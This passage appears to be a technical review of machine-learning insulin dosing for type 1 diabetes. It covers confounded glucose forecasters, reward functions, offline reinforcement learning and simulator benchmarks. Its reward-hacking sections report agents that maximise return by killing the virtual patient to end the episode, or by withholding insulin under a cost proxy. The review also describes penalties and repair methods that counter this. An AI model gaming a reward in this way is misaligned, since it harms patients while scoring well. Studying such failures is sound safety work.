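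Any difference in glucose between two runs of an episode must come from the insulin. The researchers gave each forecaster the same pairs of plans, and the table shows how often each one predicted a difference in the right direction.

| Forecaster | Basal, at 4 hours | Bolus, at 30 minutes | Bolus, at 1 hour | Bolus, at 2 hours | Bolus, at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7% | 14.5% | 11.6% | 13.3% | 85.7% |
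| GRU | 9.5% | 12.2% | 17.2% | 33.7% | 76.2% |
| iTransformer | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| PatchMLP | 5.9% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 45.6% | 76.4% |
| AttenGluco | 5.5% | 26.3% | 25.3% | 33.1% | 61.7% |
| Glimmer* | 5.6% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 42.5% | 73.4% |

The models were right for only 4.7 to 9.5% of basal changes. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the models had the effect reversed. They also ranked the basal plans in nearly the opposite order to the simulator. ARIMAX, a linear model with 98 weights, did no better than the neural networks, so the fault isn't specific to deep learning.

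The reversed effects were also large, so the models that predicted them typically had a larger error in the predicted effect than a model that ignored insulin. At four hours, the typical error in the predicted effect of a basal change was 141 mg/dL for ARIMAX and 87 to 100 mg/dL for the five neural networks. It was 52 mg/dL for DLinear, which predicts no effect because its glucose forecast can't use insulin.

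The bolus results look much better at four hours, but the same models were mostly wrong during the first two hours. At 30 minutes, three of them were right in only 7 to 8% of cases. One of the 13 bolus options added no insulin, and a model that was right about only that option would score 7.7%. The models probably did badly early on because boluses in the training data mostly came with meals, after which glucose rises for an hour or two and then comes back down. A model that has learned this pattern will predict a rise and then a fall after any extra bolus, so it will be right at four hours partly by luck.

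A model trained on real people's data shows a similar pattern. In *SSMCGM-Stream*, Isaac and Patel (2026) used 3.9 million five-minute records from 497 people with type 1 diabetes. Their forecaster's average absolute error up to three hours ahead was 27.1 mg/dL, compared with 34.0 for persistence. But when they entered a larger insulin dose, predicted glucose rose before it fell. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because isolated correction boluses made up only about a third of cases. The true response of those people at those moments is unknown, but insulin doesn't raise glucose, so the initial rise almost certainly comes from meals.

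Hospital data can produce the same error. *FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a model that generates sequences of clinical events and also links insulin to higher glucose. The paper attributes this to confounding by indication, meaning that patients receive insulin because their glucose is already high. The model's result for steroids in sepsis also had the wrong direction, probably because sicker patients receive them.

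### Evidence that confounding is the cause

Namazi and Shakeri compared the correlation between insulin and later glucose in ordinary simulated days with the correlation in episodes where they changed the insulin themselves. A correlation of +1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

| | Basal | Bolus |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in ordinary treatment | +0.451 | +0.458 |
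| Correlation when only insulin changes | −0.931 | −0.904 |
| Slope in ordinary treatment, mg/dL per unit | +65.5 | +7.5 |
| Slope when only insulin changes, mg/dL per unit | −11.5 | −3.3 |

The misleading slope has the opposite sign from the true one for both basal and bolus insulin, as in the invented example. It is almost six times as steep as the true slope for basal insulin but only about twice as steep for boluses, which may be why the models did worse on basal changes. Control-IQ raises the basal rate whenever it predicts high glucose, so a high basal rate is strong evidence that glucose is heading up.

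This fits confounding well, but Namazi and Shakeri don't claim that confounding is the only cause, or that these kinds of network could never learn the right effect. They varied doses only for testing, and could have tested the explanation more directly by also training the same models on data in which the doses varied at random.

### Poor doses, even with the right direction

Getting the direction right didn't lead to good doses. ARIMAX was the best at predicting the direction of bolus effects at four hours, but it still rarely picked the best bolus. No model picked the best of the nine basal options in more than 11.25% of episodes.

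The risk scores are more informative because a near miss raises them only slightly. The researchers scored each option with the Blood Glucose Risk Index, which penalises both lows and highs, and measured how much higher the score was for a model's choice than for the best option. Leaving Control-IQ's basal plan alone scored 3.04 points above the best option. Following any of the six models in the table scored between 4.48 and 4.94 points above it, so using them to adjust basal insulin was worse than leaving the plan alone. This remained true when the researchers limited the choice to at most twice the usual rate. For boluses, all six models did better than leaving the plan alone, though ARIMAX only barely.

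Like the match rates, these scores leave out lows after the fourth hour and compare the models with a simulator that knew about future meals. Neither limit affects the direction results, because they only compare two runs with the same meals. But all the data come from virtual adults using one dosing algorithm. Records from people who choose their own boluses would have a different pattern, and a forecaster trained on them could make larger or smaller errors.

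### Forecasters that ignore insulin

A forecaster can also fail by learning almost nothing from insulin. Miller and colleagues reported an early case in 2020, when they found that a plain LSTM didn't give physiologically plausible forecasts. Shakeri (2025), in *The Driver-Blindness Phenomenon*, reviews the problem and proposes a measure of it, where "drivers" are inputs such as insulin, meals and activity:

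driver gain = error using glucose alone − error using glucose and drivers

Both models must have the same design so that the gain comes from the extra data and not from a better network. The abstract describes the gain as typically near zero. The review's summary of the literature gives larger gains, with RMSE falling by 5 to 10% at 30 minutes and 10 to 20% by 60 minutes. These gains are still small for inputs that affect glucose so strongly. In one study that Shakeri cites, removing the meal, insulin and exercise data from a transformer even lowered its RMSE by about 0.3 mg/dL.

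A model can learn this for several reasons. Glucose changes slowly, so recent readings predict the next half hour well without any other data. Insulin and meals appear as isolated spikes, but their effects spread over hours. The records are also poor. According to Shakeri, meal times in diaries are often off by 15 to 30 minutes, and carbohydrate estimates can be wrong by 20 to 40%. The same dose also has very different effects in different people, so a model trained on a group learns an average that may suit nobody.

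Driver gain is useful to report, but it can't detect a reversed effect. If half the windows in the invented example contain a meal, a model without insulin data does best by always forecasting 150, which gives an RMSE of 30. Adding insulin data reduces the RMSE to zero, the largest possible gain, but the model still has the sign of insulin's effect wrong. Detecting this requires changing the dose and checking the response. Shakeri recommends doing so in the UVA/Padova simulator, with scenarios that contain only insulin or only carbohydrate.

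### Building in physiology

One remedy is to turn each dose into a smooth curve before it reaches the network, so that the network doesn't have to learn insulin's delay from isolated spikes. Insulin on board is a curve of this kind. Isaac and Patel use the following one, where t is the time since the dose and τ is the time of the peak:

effect at time t = (t ÷ τ) × e^(1 − t ÷ τ)

Their model learned plausible peak times of about 65 minutes for insulin and 30 minutes for carbohydrate. But the curve sets only the timing, so the layers after it can still make predicted glucose rise or fall in response to insulin. In this model, those layers produced the initial rise. Smoothing can help a model use insulin data, but it doesn't remove confounding.

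A stronger approach also limits the direction of an input's effect. In *Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables*, Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens (2023) keep the effect of a rare input, such as a meal, in a separate part of the network and use medical knowledge to restrict what that part can learn. On simulated data with accurate records, their model's RMSE was 13.07 mg/dL and the baseline's was 14.14, but the 95% intervals overlap (11.77 to 14.16, and 12.69 to 15.27). The advantage shrank as the researchers added errors to the records. Since real carbohydrate counts are often badly wrong, the benefit for patients would probably be smaller. A lower RMSE also doesn't show that the model would correctly predict the effect of a changed dose.

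Rubin-Falcone and colleagues examined that question in a 2024 paper on "control-ready" forecasters, meaning forecasters suitable for choosing doses. Namazi and Shakeri cite the paper as a reason to test models on changed doses as well as recorded ones.

Hybrid models combine neural networks with equations for how glucose and insulin interact, but the equations don't guarantee that the models will correctly predict that insulin lowers glucose. Shakeri describes 2024 experiments in which Zou and colleagues trained such models only to reduce forecast error. The neural networks overrode the equations, and some models predicted that insulin raises glucose. Many flexible models forecast glucose accurately but ranked treatments no better than chance.

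Zou and colleagues responded by adding a second goal to training:

loss = (1 − α) × forecast error + α × ranking error

To calculate the ranking error, the program makes three forecasts from the same history, for example with 0, 50 and 100 grams of extra carbohydrate. It penalises the model unless the forecast with 100 grams has the highest average glucose. With extra insulin, the forecast with the smallest addition should have the highest average. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the ranking error counts. Shakeri reports that this method greatly reduced ranking mistakes with little loss of accuracy.

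### Penalising the wrong response

Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues leave out the physiological equations and keep only basic facts about the direction and size of the effects of insulin and carbohydrate. Their method builds on flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into a forecast through a series of small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how the network's output would change with slightly more insulin or carbohydrate. It adds a penalty if the response, converted to mg/dL, falls outside −60 to −30 for a unit of insulin or +5 to +80 for 25 grams of carbohydrate. Neither range includes zero, so the penalty also applies to a model that ignores these inputs.

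They tested the method on 100 virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator, each with 56 days of data. To check how the forecasts responded, they added 2 units of insulin or 50 grams of carbohydrate at the start of a two-hour forecast. "Right direction" is the average share of time steps at which each addition moved the forecast the correct way. "Both right" is the share of time steps at which insulin lowered the forecast and carbohydrate raised it. The last three models used the ranking loss. Errors and responses are in mg/dL.

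| Model | RMSE, 30 minutes | RMSE, 2 hours | Right direction | Both right | Average response to 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, no penalty | 8.8 | 18.3 | 47.8% | 0.2% | 15.8 |
| Flow matching, full penalty | 9.1 | 24.9 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 7.6 |
| LSTM (α = 0.7) | 5.0 | 13.1 | 89.9% | 80.3% | 3.3 |
| Neural equations without physiology (α = 0.7) | 9.6 | 20.9 | 94.1% | 89.4% | 1.1 |
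| Neural equations with physiology (α = 0.1) | 8.2 | 19.4 | 76.2% | 60.9% | 2.9 |

Without the penalty, the flow-matching model predicted the direction of an input's effect correctly about half the time on average, but almost never for both inputs at once. This suggests that it had one of the two effects backwards nearly everywhere, presumably insulin's. The penalty corrected this but raised the two-hour error by 36%. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because a confounded association does help predict ordinary records.

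The paper claims that its own method best balances accuracy and response, but that depends on how much weight one gives to each. The LSTM had about half the two-hour error and got both directions right at four in five steps. Its response to insulin was weaker, but the researchers didn't compare any model's response with what the simulator would have done, so the results don't show whether 7.6 or 3.3 mg/dL is closer to the truth. The penalty also trains the model to do what the direction scores measure, so high scores are less impressive than they look.

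The size of the response matters as much as its sign. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, but a model has learned that it lowers glucose by only 15. To bring glucose from 200 down to 110 mg/dL, a controller using that model would give 6 units instead of 3, and glucose would fall towards 20 mg/dL.

Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues describe the penalty as a constraint on what the model learns, not as proof that the model has found the causal effect. They use the same ranges for every patient, although people differ widely in insulin sensitivity. They also haven't tested the method on real records.

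### Varying doses on purpose

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which part of the dose is chosen at random. In the invented example, the person could toss a coin at each meal to decide between one unit and three. Glucose would end at 210 after one unit and 150 after three, so the two extra units would change it by −60, or −30 per unit. This works even if nobody logs meal sizes, because the coin toss is unrelated to how much the person eats. The comparison has to include only meals, since adding windows without a meal or insulin would bring the confounding back.

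In a simulator, such data cost almost nothing. In people, the difficulty is that small changes in dose teach little and large ones are risky. For a simple comparison of this kind, the uncertainty in the estimated effect of one unit is roughly

standard error = spread of glucose ÷ (spread of dose × √number of meals)

where "spread" means the standard deviation. If glucose after similar meals varies by 50 mg/dL for other reasons, a coin toss between one and three units needs about 100 meals to reach a standard error of 5 mg/dL per unit, or roughly a month. A much safer toss between 1.8 and 2.2 units needs about 2,500 meals, or more than two years. Something similar may have limited the LSTM in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Carbohydrate-counting errors of up to 20% already varied its training doses a little, but it still couldn't separate the effects of meals and insulin.

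Pooling data from many people would shorten the wait, but it would give an average effect that could be wrong for any one of them. A trial could also allow larger changes only when glucose is well above the low range. That would be safer, but the forecaster would learn insulin's effect only at high glucose, and a controller most needs an accurate estimate of that effect when glucose is close to 70.

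## What the reward tells a dosing agent to do

An agent could predict the effect of every dose perfectly and still dose badly, because it also needs a way to rank the outcomes. Lows, highs and large swings in glucose harm people in different ways, but reinforcement learning needs a single number, the reward, at each step. Khamesian and colleagues note that rewards for type 1 diabetes have no standard form and tend to differ between studies.

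### From clinical aims to one number

The simplest reward is 1 for a reading between 70 and 180 mg/dL and 0 for any other, so an agent that maximises the total also maximises time in range. But this reward treats 40 mg/dL and 185 mg/dL as equally bad. Many researchers instead use a risk function, which gives every glucose level its own penalty, and make the reward the negative of that penalty. Two are common, where g is glucose in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm:

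Kovatchev risk = 10 × (1.509 × (ln(g)^1.084 − 5.381))²

Magni risk = 10 × (3.5506 × (ln(g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

(The version of the Magni formula that Fox and colleagues print has a different first constant and different brackets. It gives about 553 at 70 mg/dL instead of the 25 they intend.)

The logarithm compresses the upper end of the scale. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) explains that this helps because a rise from 180 to 250 mg/dL is more than three times as large as a fall from 70 to 50 mg/dL but adds a similar amount of risk.

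| Glucose, mg/dL | Time-in-range reward | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 36.4 | 84.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| 70 | 1 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 139 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 1 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 0 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| 280 | 0 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| 400 | 0 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

The Kovatchev function assigns equal risk to the two ends of the target range, 70 and 180. The Magni function puts much more weight on lows, so 50 is as bad as 400. An hour at 50 carries the same penalty as one hour at 250 under Kovatchev, but the same as 3.2 hours at 250 under Magni. The ideal level is about 112 for Kovatchev and 139 for Magni, so an agent trained on Magni is rewarded for keeping glucose higher.

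The Kovatchev risk also splits into a part for low glucose and a part for high glucose, as *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* describes. Averaging each part over time gives a Low Blood Glucose Index and a High Blood Glucose Index. A designer could weight the two indices differently.

All three measures leave something out. Suppose glucose alternates between 75 and 175 all day. Time in range is 100%, the same as for a steady 125, but the coefficient of variation is 40%, above the goal of 36% or less. The risk functions do penalise this swing, with an average Magni risk of 11.5, compared with 0.6 for the steady level. However, they score each reading separately, so the order of the readings doesn't affect the average, and a fast fall adds no extra penalty. They also leave out the work that a dosing policy creates for the patient, such as extra snacks and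 alarms.

Some researchers add terms to the reward to fill these gaps. Khamesian and colleagues include rules about behaviour, based on quantities such as the time since the last meal or insulin dose. They calculate the glucose part of their reward from predicted glucose over the next hour. If the forecaster wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose, an agent trained on this kind of reward will learn the same mistake.

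### Does the choice matter?

The choice of reward seems to matter a lot, at least in simulation. Zhu and colleagues tried four hand-made rewards. The first gave −10 for the most extreme readings and −1 for other readings out of range, and it led to 75% time in range. The second limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and reached 88%. The third added slopes so that the penalty grew as glucose moved further out of range, and reached 86%. The fourth adjusted those slopes and reached 93%. They report only time in range for this comparison, so it doesn't show which reward was safest. The fourth reward penalizes 50 mg/dL as much as 260 mg/dL, which is close to Kovatchev's balance between lows and highs and far from Magni's.

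A pure time-in-range reward can also be hard to learn from. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), agents trained on it sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. Readings of 350 and 250 both score 0, so the agent gets no reward for lowering glucose until it reaches 180. *Basal-Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes (T1D) Patients Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a finer version for overnight basal insulin that counts readings in three nested ranges, the narrowest from 105 to 115. This separates good readings from slightly better ones, but 40 and 190 still fall outside all three.

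The evidence on Magni is mixed. Fox and colleagues also tried time in range and distance from a target as rewards, and chose Magni because it led to fewer lows. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* compares rewards with clinical measures across individual days of patient data, and Magni was one of the two rewards that tracked time in range and time below range least closely. These findings are compatible because an hour at 65 and an hour at 45 add the same amount to time below range, but their Magni risks are 31 and 69. Some mismatch is therefore desirable in a reward that accounts for the depth of a low.

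### When ending the episode scores best

Magni risk is never below zero, so its negative, used as a reward, is never positive. Training happens in episodes, and the simulator ends an episode early if glucose reaches a level that a person could not survive. Fox and colleagues point out that the agent can therefore get the best total reward by killing the virtual patient as fast as possible, which ends the episode.

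Suppose glucose stays at 280 mg/dL, where the reward is −25 per step. With a discount of 0.99, the total is

−25 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −25 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −2,500

If the episode ends immediately, the total is 0, which is better.

In practice, a lethal overdose takes time to act, and the agent receives negative rewards until then. If it took two hours at an average risk of 100, the total would be about −2,140, which is still better than −2,500 but much worse than the −650 of a policy with a steady risk of 6.5. The exploit therefore mainly improves the return of an agent that can't yet control glucose, as is the case for every agent early in training.

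Fox and colleagues add a penalty of −100,000 if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL. In the example, ending the episode now avoids 2,500 points of negative reward but incurs the 100,000-point penalty. Even holding glucose at 10 mg/dL forever would give a total reward of only about −40,000, so no level within the limits is bad enough to make ending the episode worthwhile. In a test on six virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of runs with catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%.

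Another fix is to make ordinary rewards positive. When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward. A steady reward of −25 becomes +75, worth 7,500 in total, which the agent now loses if the episode ends. If episodes never ended, adding a constant would not change which policy is best. They made this change because the large penalty made total rewards erratic during training, and they considered it safe because these policies started out stable. Even so, the adapted policies failed about three times as often as those trained from scratch. Dropping the penalty may have contributed, but the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the shorter training.

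Average risk is also a poor guide to rare, severe failures. An hour at 40 mg/dL adds only about 0.35 to the average Magni risk over ten days. When Fox and colleagues picked the version of each policy with the lowest average risk on validation runs, nearly a fifth of test runs ended in catastrophic failure. They reduced that share to 0.07% by first discarding every version under which glucose fell below 30 mg/dL in validation.

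### An agent rewarded for cutting costs

A proxy is a reward that stands in for a harder aim. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the proxy but does badly on the true aim. Glucose control has become a standard test case for reward hacking, beginning with *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022).

They used glycaemic risk as the proxy and the patient's expected cost as the "true" reward, the reverse of what one might expect. The cost included $1,350 for each emergency visit for low glucose and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. They trained soft actor-critic agents with neural networks of different sizes. Larger networks reduced risk more but gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. At those prices, the total cost rises only if an agent uses more than 4,200 extra units of insulin for each emergency visit it prevents.

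Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment because a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest treatment, and some people do ration insulin to save money. But most clinicians would consider lower risk a success even if the insulin cost more, so whether this is misalignment depends heavily on whose aim counts as the true one. The decline was also gradual, without the sudden changes in behaviour that Pan and colleagues found in some of their other tasks.

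*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) swapped the roles of cost and health risk, making cost the proxy and health risk the true aim. This is a more natural example of a bad reward, and later papers have kept this setup.

They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under an existing "base" policy, which in their case imitates a PID controller. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Lower cost and better health plausibly go together under ordinary treatment, because avoiding low glucose avoids emergency visits. But withholding insulin also avoids low glucose and saves money, and the resulting high glucose adds no cost if the only prices are those that Pan and colleagues give.

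The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. The last column divides that reward by 5,760, the number of steps in a 20-day episode, to convert it roughly to average Magni risk. The episode length comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which uses the same task.

| Policy | True reward, thousands | Approximate risk per step |
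|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 13 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 | 104 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual doses | −73.4 | 13 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unusual situations and doses | −47.6 | 8 |
| Trained on health risk | −43.4 | 8 |

A steady glucose of about 590 mg/dL would give a risk of 104 and would be an emergency for a real person with type 1 diabetes.

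The two penalties in the table both keep the agent close to the base policy, but they measure closeness differently. A penalty for unusual doses compares the doses that the two policies would give in the same situation. An agent can keep this penalty small by giving slightly less insulin each time, and glucose still drifts far out of range as the shortfall adds up. The more successful penalty compares how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and dose:

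score = proxy reward − λ × √(average of (new frequency ÷ base frequency) − 1)

The average is over the situations that arise under the new policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the base policy spends 1% of its time above 300 mg/dL and the new policy spends 50%, the ratio there is 50, so persistent high glucose brings a large penalty. Training with this penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report results for each penalty at the strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy would not have.

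The task is quite artificial, since a manufacturer is unlikely to train a pump to save money on insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a sensible reward fails. It does show that a reward can track health under ordinary treatment and stop tracking it once an agent optimises it, much as a forecaster can be accurate for ordinary doses and wrong for new ones.

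*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that episodes with higher rewards also had more time in range, and presents this as confirmation that the agents weren't exploiting quirks of the simulator. The correlation was measured in the same simulator, so it can't rule that out. The paper also reports the risk index and the coefficient of variation alongside time in range, which is a sounder precaution.

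### Repairing a bad reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from the cost proxy and try to correct it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + learned correction

Each round trains an agent on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy. A judge picks the better run in each pair, and a network learns a correction to the reward that fits these preferences. Many corrections would fit, so the training method favours small ones. It does not change the proxy reward where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, it lowers the score of the worse run instead of raising the score of the better one.

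On the glucose task, this repair method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tested, including learning a reward from preferences alone. It also beat the reference policy, which had learned from only a few demonstrations by a PID controller. However, the preferences came from the true reward, with some random noise, rather than from people. A human judge would have to compare two 20-day glucose records, which is hard even for a specialist. The repair was also incomplete. When the researchers trained an agent on the repaired glucose reward for longer than they had during the repairs, its results eventually got worse, and someone without access to the true reward would not know when to stop training.

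Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, leave the proxy as it is and train the agent to distrust it. They consider every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train for the worst of them. The worst case reduces to one formula:

score = r × proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(distance − proxy²)

"Proxy" is the agent's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and "distance" is the quantity under the square root in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The two weights are 0.9 and 0.44 when r = 0.9, the value Liu and colleagues used for glucose, and 0.5 and 0.87 when r = 0.5. An agent with a less trustworthy proxy therefore has to stay closer to familiar treatment.

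Across their tasks, they report better worst-case scores than the earlier method and competitive true rewards. The worst-case result is unsurprising because the method trains for it. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, and that their estimate of the distance may miss rare situations. In glucose control, these include severe lows.

### Learning the aim from patients

Patients could also help to define the reward from the start. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, designed a system called PAINT in which a person looks at their past glucose and insulin data and draws a line underneath. The line runs from −1, for moments that go against their goal, to +1, for moments that match it. A network learns to predict the line and then labels the rest of the person's data. The dosing policy trains on those labels without trying new doses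 on the patient, and it chooses doses to maximise

λ × Q-value − (dose − safe dose)²

The safe dose comes from a policy trained on Magni risk. The patient adjusts λ with a slider. At zero, the policy copies the safe doses, and higher settings give the patient's preferences more influence.

Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT on three virtual patients, using formulas in place of human sketches. They tried three ways of drawing each of three goals: more time in range, less time below range, and lower variability. All nine sketches improved the chosen measure, but their effect on risk varied. With no glucose target set, the total reward was −20,680. One sketch for more time in range raised that time by 3.8 percentage points with a reward of −17,560, while another raised it by 6.4 points with a reward of −24,180. Two people with the same goal could therefore draw sketches that change risk in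 opposite directions. The riskiest sketch for each goal labelled doses or used changes in glucose instead of marking good glucose levels.

PAINT also had lower overall risk than a PID controller adjusted for the same goals. That comparison somewhat favours PAINT, because the researchers chose the PID setting that best met each goal and let its risk rise up to a fixed cap.

The labels did not always have the intended effect. To encourage earlier insulin for regular meals, the researchers rewarded larger doses in the two hours before mealtimes. The policy gave more insulin after meals instead, probably because the recorded doses varied much more after meals than before them. Time in range after meals still rose, from 33.2% to 44.2%.

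Another test dealt with compression lows, false low readings that occur when someone lies on their sensor. The reward favoured more insulin whenever glucose changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. This reduced variability afterwards, but a real rapid fall can also meet that condition, and extra insulin would then be dangerous.

Performance held up surprisingly well with 80% of the labels reversed and deteriorated significantly only when all of them were wrong. Emerson and colleagues rightly present this as a safety benefit. But if reversing most of a patient's instructions makes little difference, those instructions can't have much influence on the policy. Much of its behaviour probably still comes from the safe policy and the recorded doses.

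### Who sets the balance between highs and lows

Every reward implies how many hours of high glucose are as bad as one hour of low glucose. Under two hypothetical policies, every low reading is 60 mg/dL, every high reading is 220 and all others are 130.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Time below range | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Time above range | 24.0% | 16.5% |
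| Average Kovatchev risk | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Average Magni risk | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Magni risk with the penalty for lows doubled | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Both policies meet the goals for most adults for time in, below and above range. B scores higher when the reward is time in range or Kovatchev, A scores slightly higher with Magni, and A scores clearly higher when the penalty for lows is doubled. For an older adult, whose time below range should be under 1%, only A is acceptable. The same is probably true for someone who no longer gets warning signs of a low. A younger person who notices lows early and worries about long-term damage could reasonably prefer B.

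The researcher usually makes this choice by picking a formula, and the patient never sees it. Patients should have a say because they live with both kinds of harm, but few could judge whether an hour at 50 mg/dL is as bad as 3.2 hours at 250. They could more easily choose a glucose target, or compare the times in, above and below range that each setting is likely to produce. Clinicians could then set a maximum for time below range, and patients could choose among the policies that stay under it. A heavier penalty for lows can't guarantee such a maximum, because a large enough improvement in high glucose will still outweigh it, which is one reason to keep safety limits separate from the reward.

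## Learning and testing a policy without risking patients

An agent can't learn by trial and error on a patient, because it would give dangerous doses along the way, as Fox and colleagues' agents did in simulation. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* calls experimental injections of this kind "out of the question for real patients". Training in a simulator harms nobody, but the agent also learns the simulator's simplifications. Offline reinforcement learning uses records instead, so the agent learns only from doses that a person or device has already given. It can't try other doses, which makes a policy harder to train and test.

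### Learning from recorded doses

Each step of a recording contains a state, a dose, a reward and the next state. The Q-learning update uses only these four values, so a program can apply it to old records in any order. The agent can also improve on the recorded treatment. Suppose one dose brought glucose from 250 to 160 mg/dL on Monday, and another brought it from 160 to 120 on Thursday. Q-learning can combine the two decisions into a policy that brings glucose from 250 to 120, even though this didn't happen on any single day in the records.

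The trouble comes from doses that the records don't contain. In this invented example, a network has learned Q-values for one state:

| Dose | Times in the records | True Q-value | Estimated Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 40 | −60 | −61 |
| 1 unit | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| 2 units | 30 | −55 | −54 |
| 6 units | 0 | −400 | −20 |

The estimates for the first three doses are good because training compared them with what happened. The network produces a number for every dose, but it has no data on 6 units, so that estimate is a guess. Picking the highest Q-value favours guesses that are too high, just as picking the best forecast did for dose plans. Here the agent would give 6 units, the most dangerous dose in the table.

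An online agent makes the same mistake, but it lowers its estimate after giving the dose and observing the crash in glucose. An offline agent never gives the dose during training, so its estimate stays at −20. The error also spreads to earlier doses. If the step before this state had a reward of −3 and the discount is 0.99, the update target for the earlier dose is −3 + 0.99 × (−20) = −22.8, but the correct value is −52.5. The earlier dose now looks far better than it is, even though it appears many times in the records. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same fault for medical treatments in general.

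### Three ways to stay near the data

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the doses the agent can consider. A separate network, the generator, learns to produce doses like those in the records for a given state. The agent adjusts these candidates slightly and picks the one with the highest Q-value. In the example, the generator might propose 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8 units, so the agent would not consider 6 units, the dose with the wrong estimate. BCQ also trains two Q-networks and relies mainly on the lower estimate, because two networks are less likely to both overestimate a dose than one is alone.

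Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the Q-values themselves. In simplified form, its loss is

loss = usual squared error + α × (Q-values across all doses − Q-value of the recorded dose)

The extra term lowers the estimates for doses in general and raises the estimate for the dose in the record, so nothing offsets the reduction for an unrecorded dose. With a large enough α, the estimate for 6 units would drop below −50 and the agent would choose 1 unit.

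TD3-BC adds behaviour cloning to an online algorithm called TD3. It trains the policy to maximise

λ × Q-value − (policy's dose − recorded dose)²

Suppose the recorded dose was 1 unit. With λ = 0.5, giving 1 unit scores −25 and giving 6 units scores −10 − 25 = −35, so the safe dose scores higher. With λ = 1, the scores are −50 and −45, so the dangerous dose again scores higher. The method therefore depends on a sensible λ. TD3 itself also uses the lower of two Q-values and averages over small random changes in the dose, so a narrow spike in the estimates has less influence. Emerson and colleagues later adapted this formula for PAINT.

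### A test on 30 virtual patients

Emerson and colleagues ran the reference study of these methods for glucose control. For each of the 30 virtual patients in Simglucose, they tuned a PID controller and used it to set the basal rate for 208 simulated days, with a reading every three minutes. A standard calculator determined the meal boluses. To vary the records, they added drifting random noise to the basal doses and a 10% error to the carbohydrate counts.

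The researchers trained each agent on one patient's records and then had it set that patient's basal rate. The agent received nine glucose readings from the past four hours and estimates of the insulin and carbohydrate still active. Its reward was the negative of Magni risk, with a large penalty for lethal glucose levels. The researchers kept the original training settings because tuning them would have required testing policies on the patient. They trained each method three times per patient and tested each result in three ten-day runs, for a total of 270 runs per method.

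| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Coefficient of variation | Runs ending in lethal glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 35.1% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Soft actor-critic, trained online | 34.9% | 4.1% | 29.6% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC increased time in range by 3.7 percentage points compared with PID, or about 53 minutes a day, and slightly reduced time below range. BCQ increased time in range by as much but more than doubled time below range. CQL had the fewest lows but left glucose above 180 mg/dL for almost 44% of the time. The gain in time in range from TD3-BC was 4.2 points in adults, 1.4 in adolescents and 5.9 in children, whose time below range also fell from 1.7% to 0.3%. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the carbohydrate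 estimate, which the PID formula does not use.

The reduction in risk is less certain. The overall average total reward is −49,077 for PID and −37,955 for TD3-BC, an improvement of 23%. But the three age groups have ten patients each, so the overall average should equal the average of the group results, which is −39,221 for PID and −36,871 for TD3-BC, an improvement of only 6%. The gain in time in range is about the same with either calculation.

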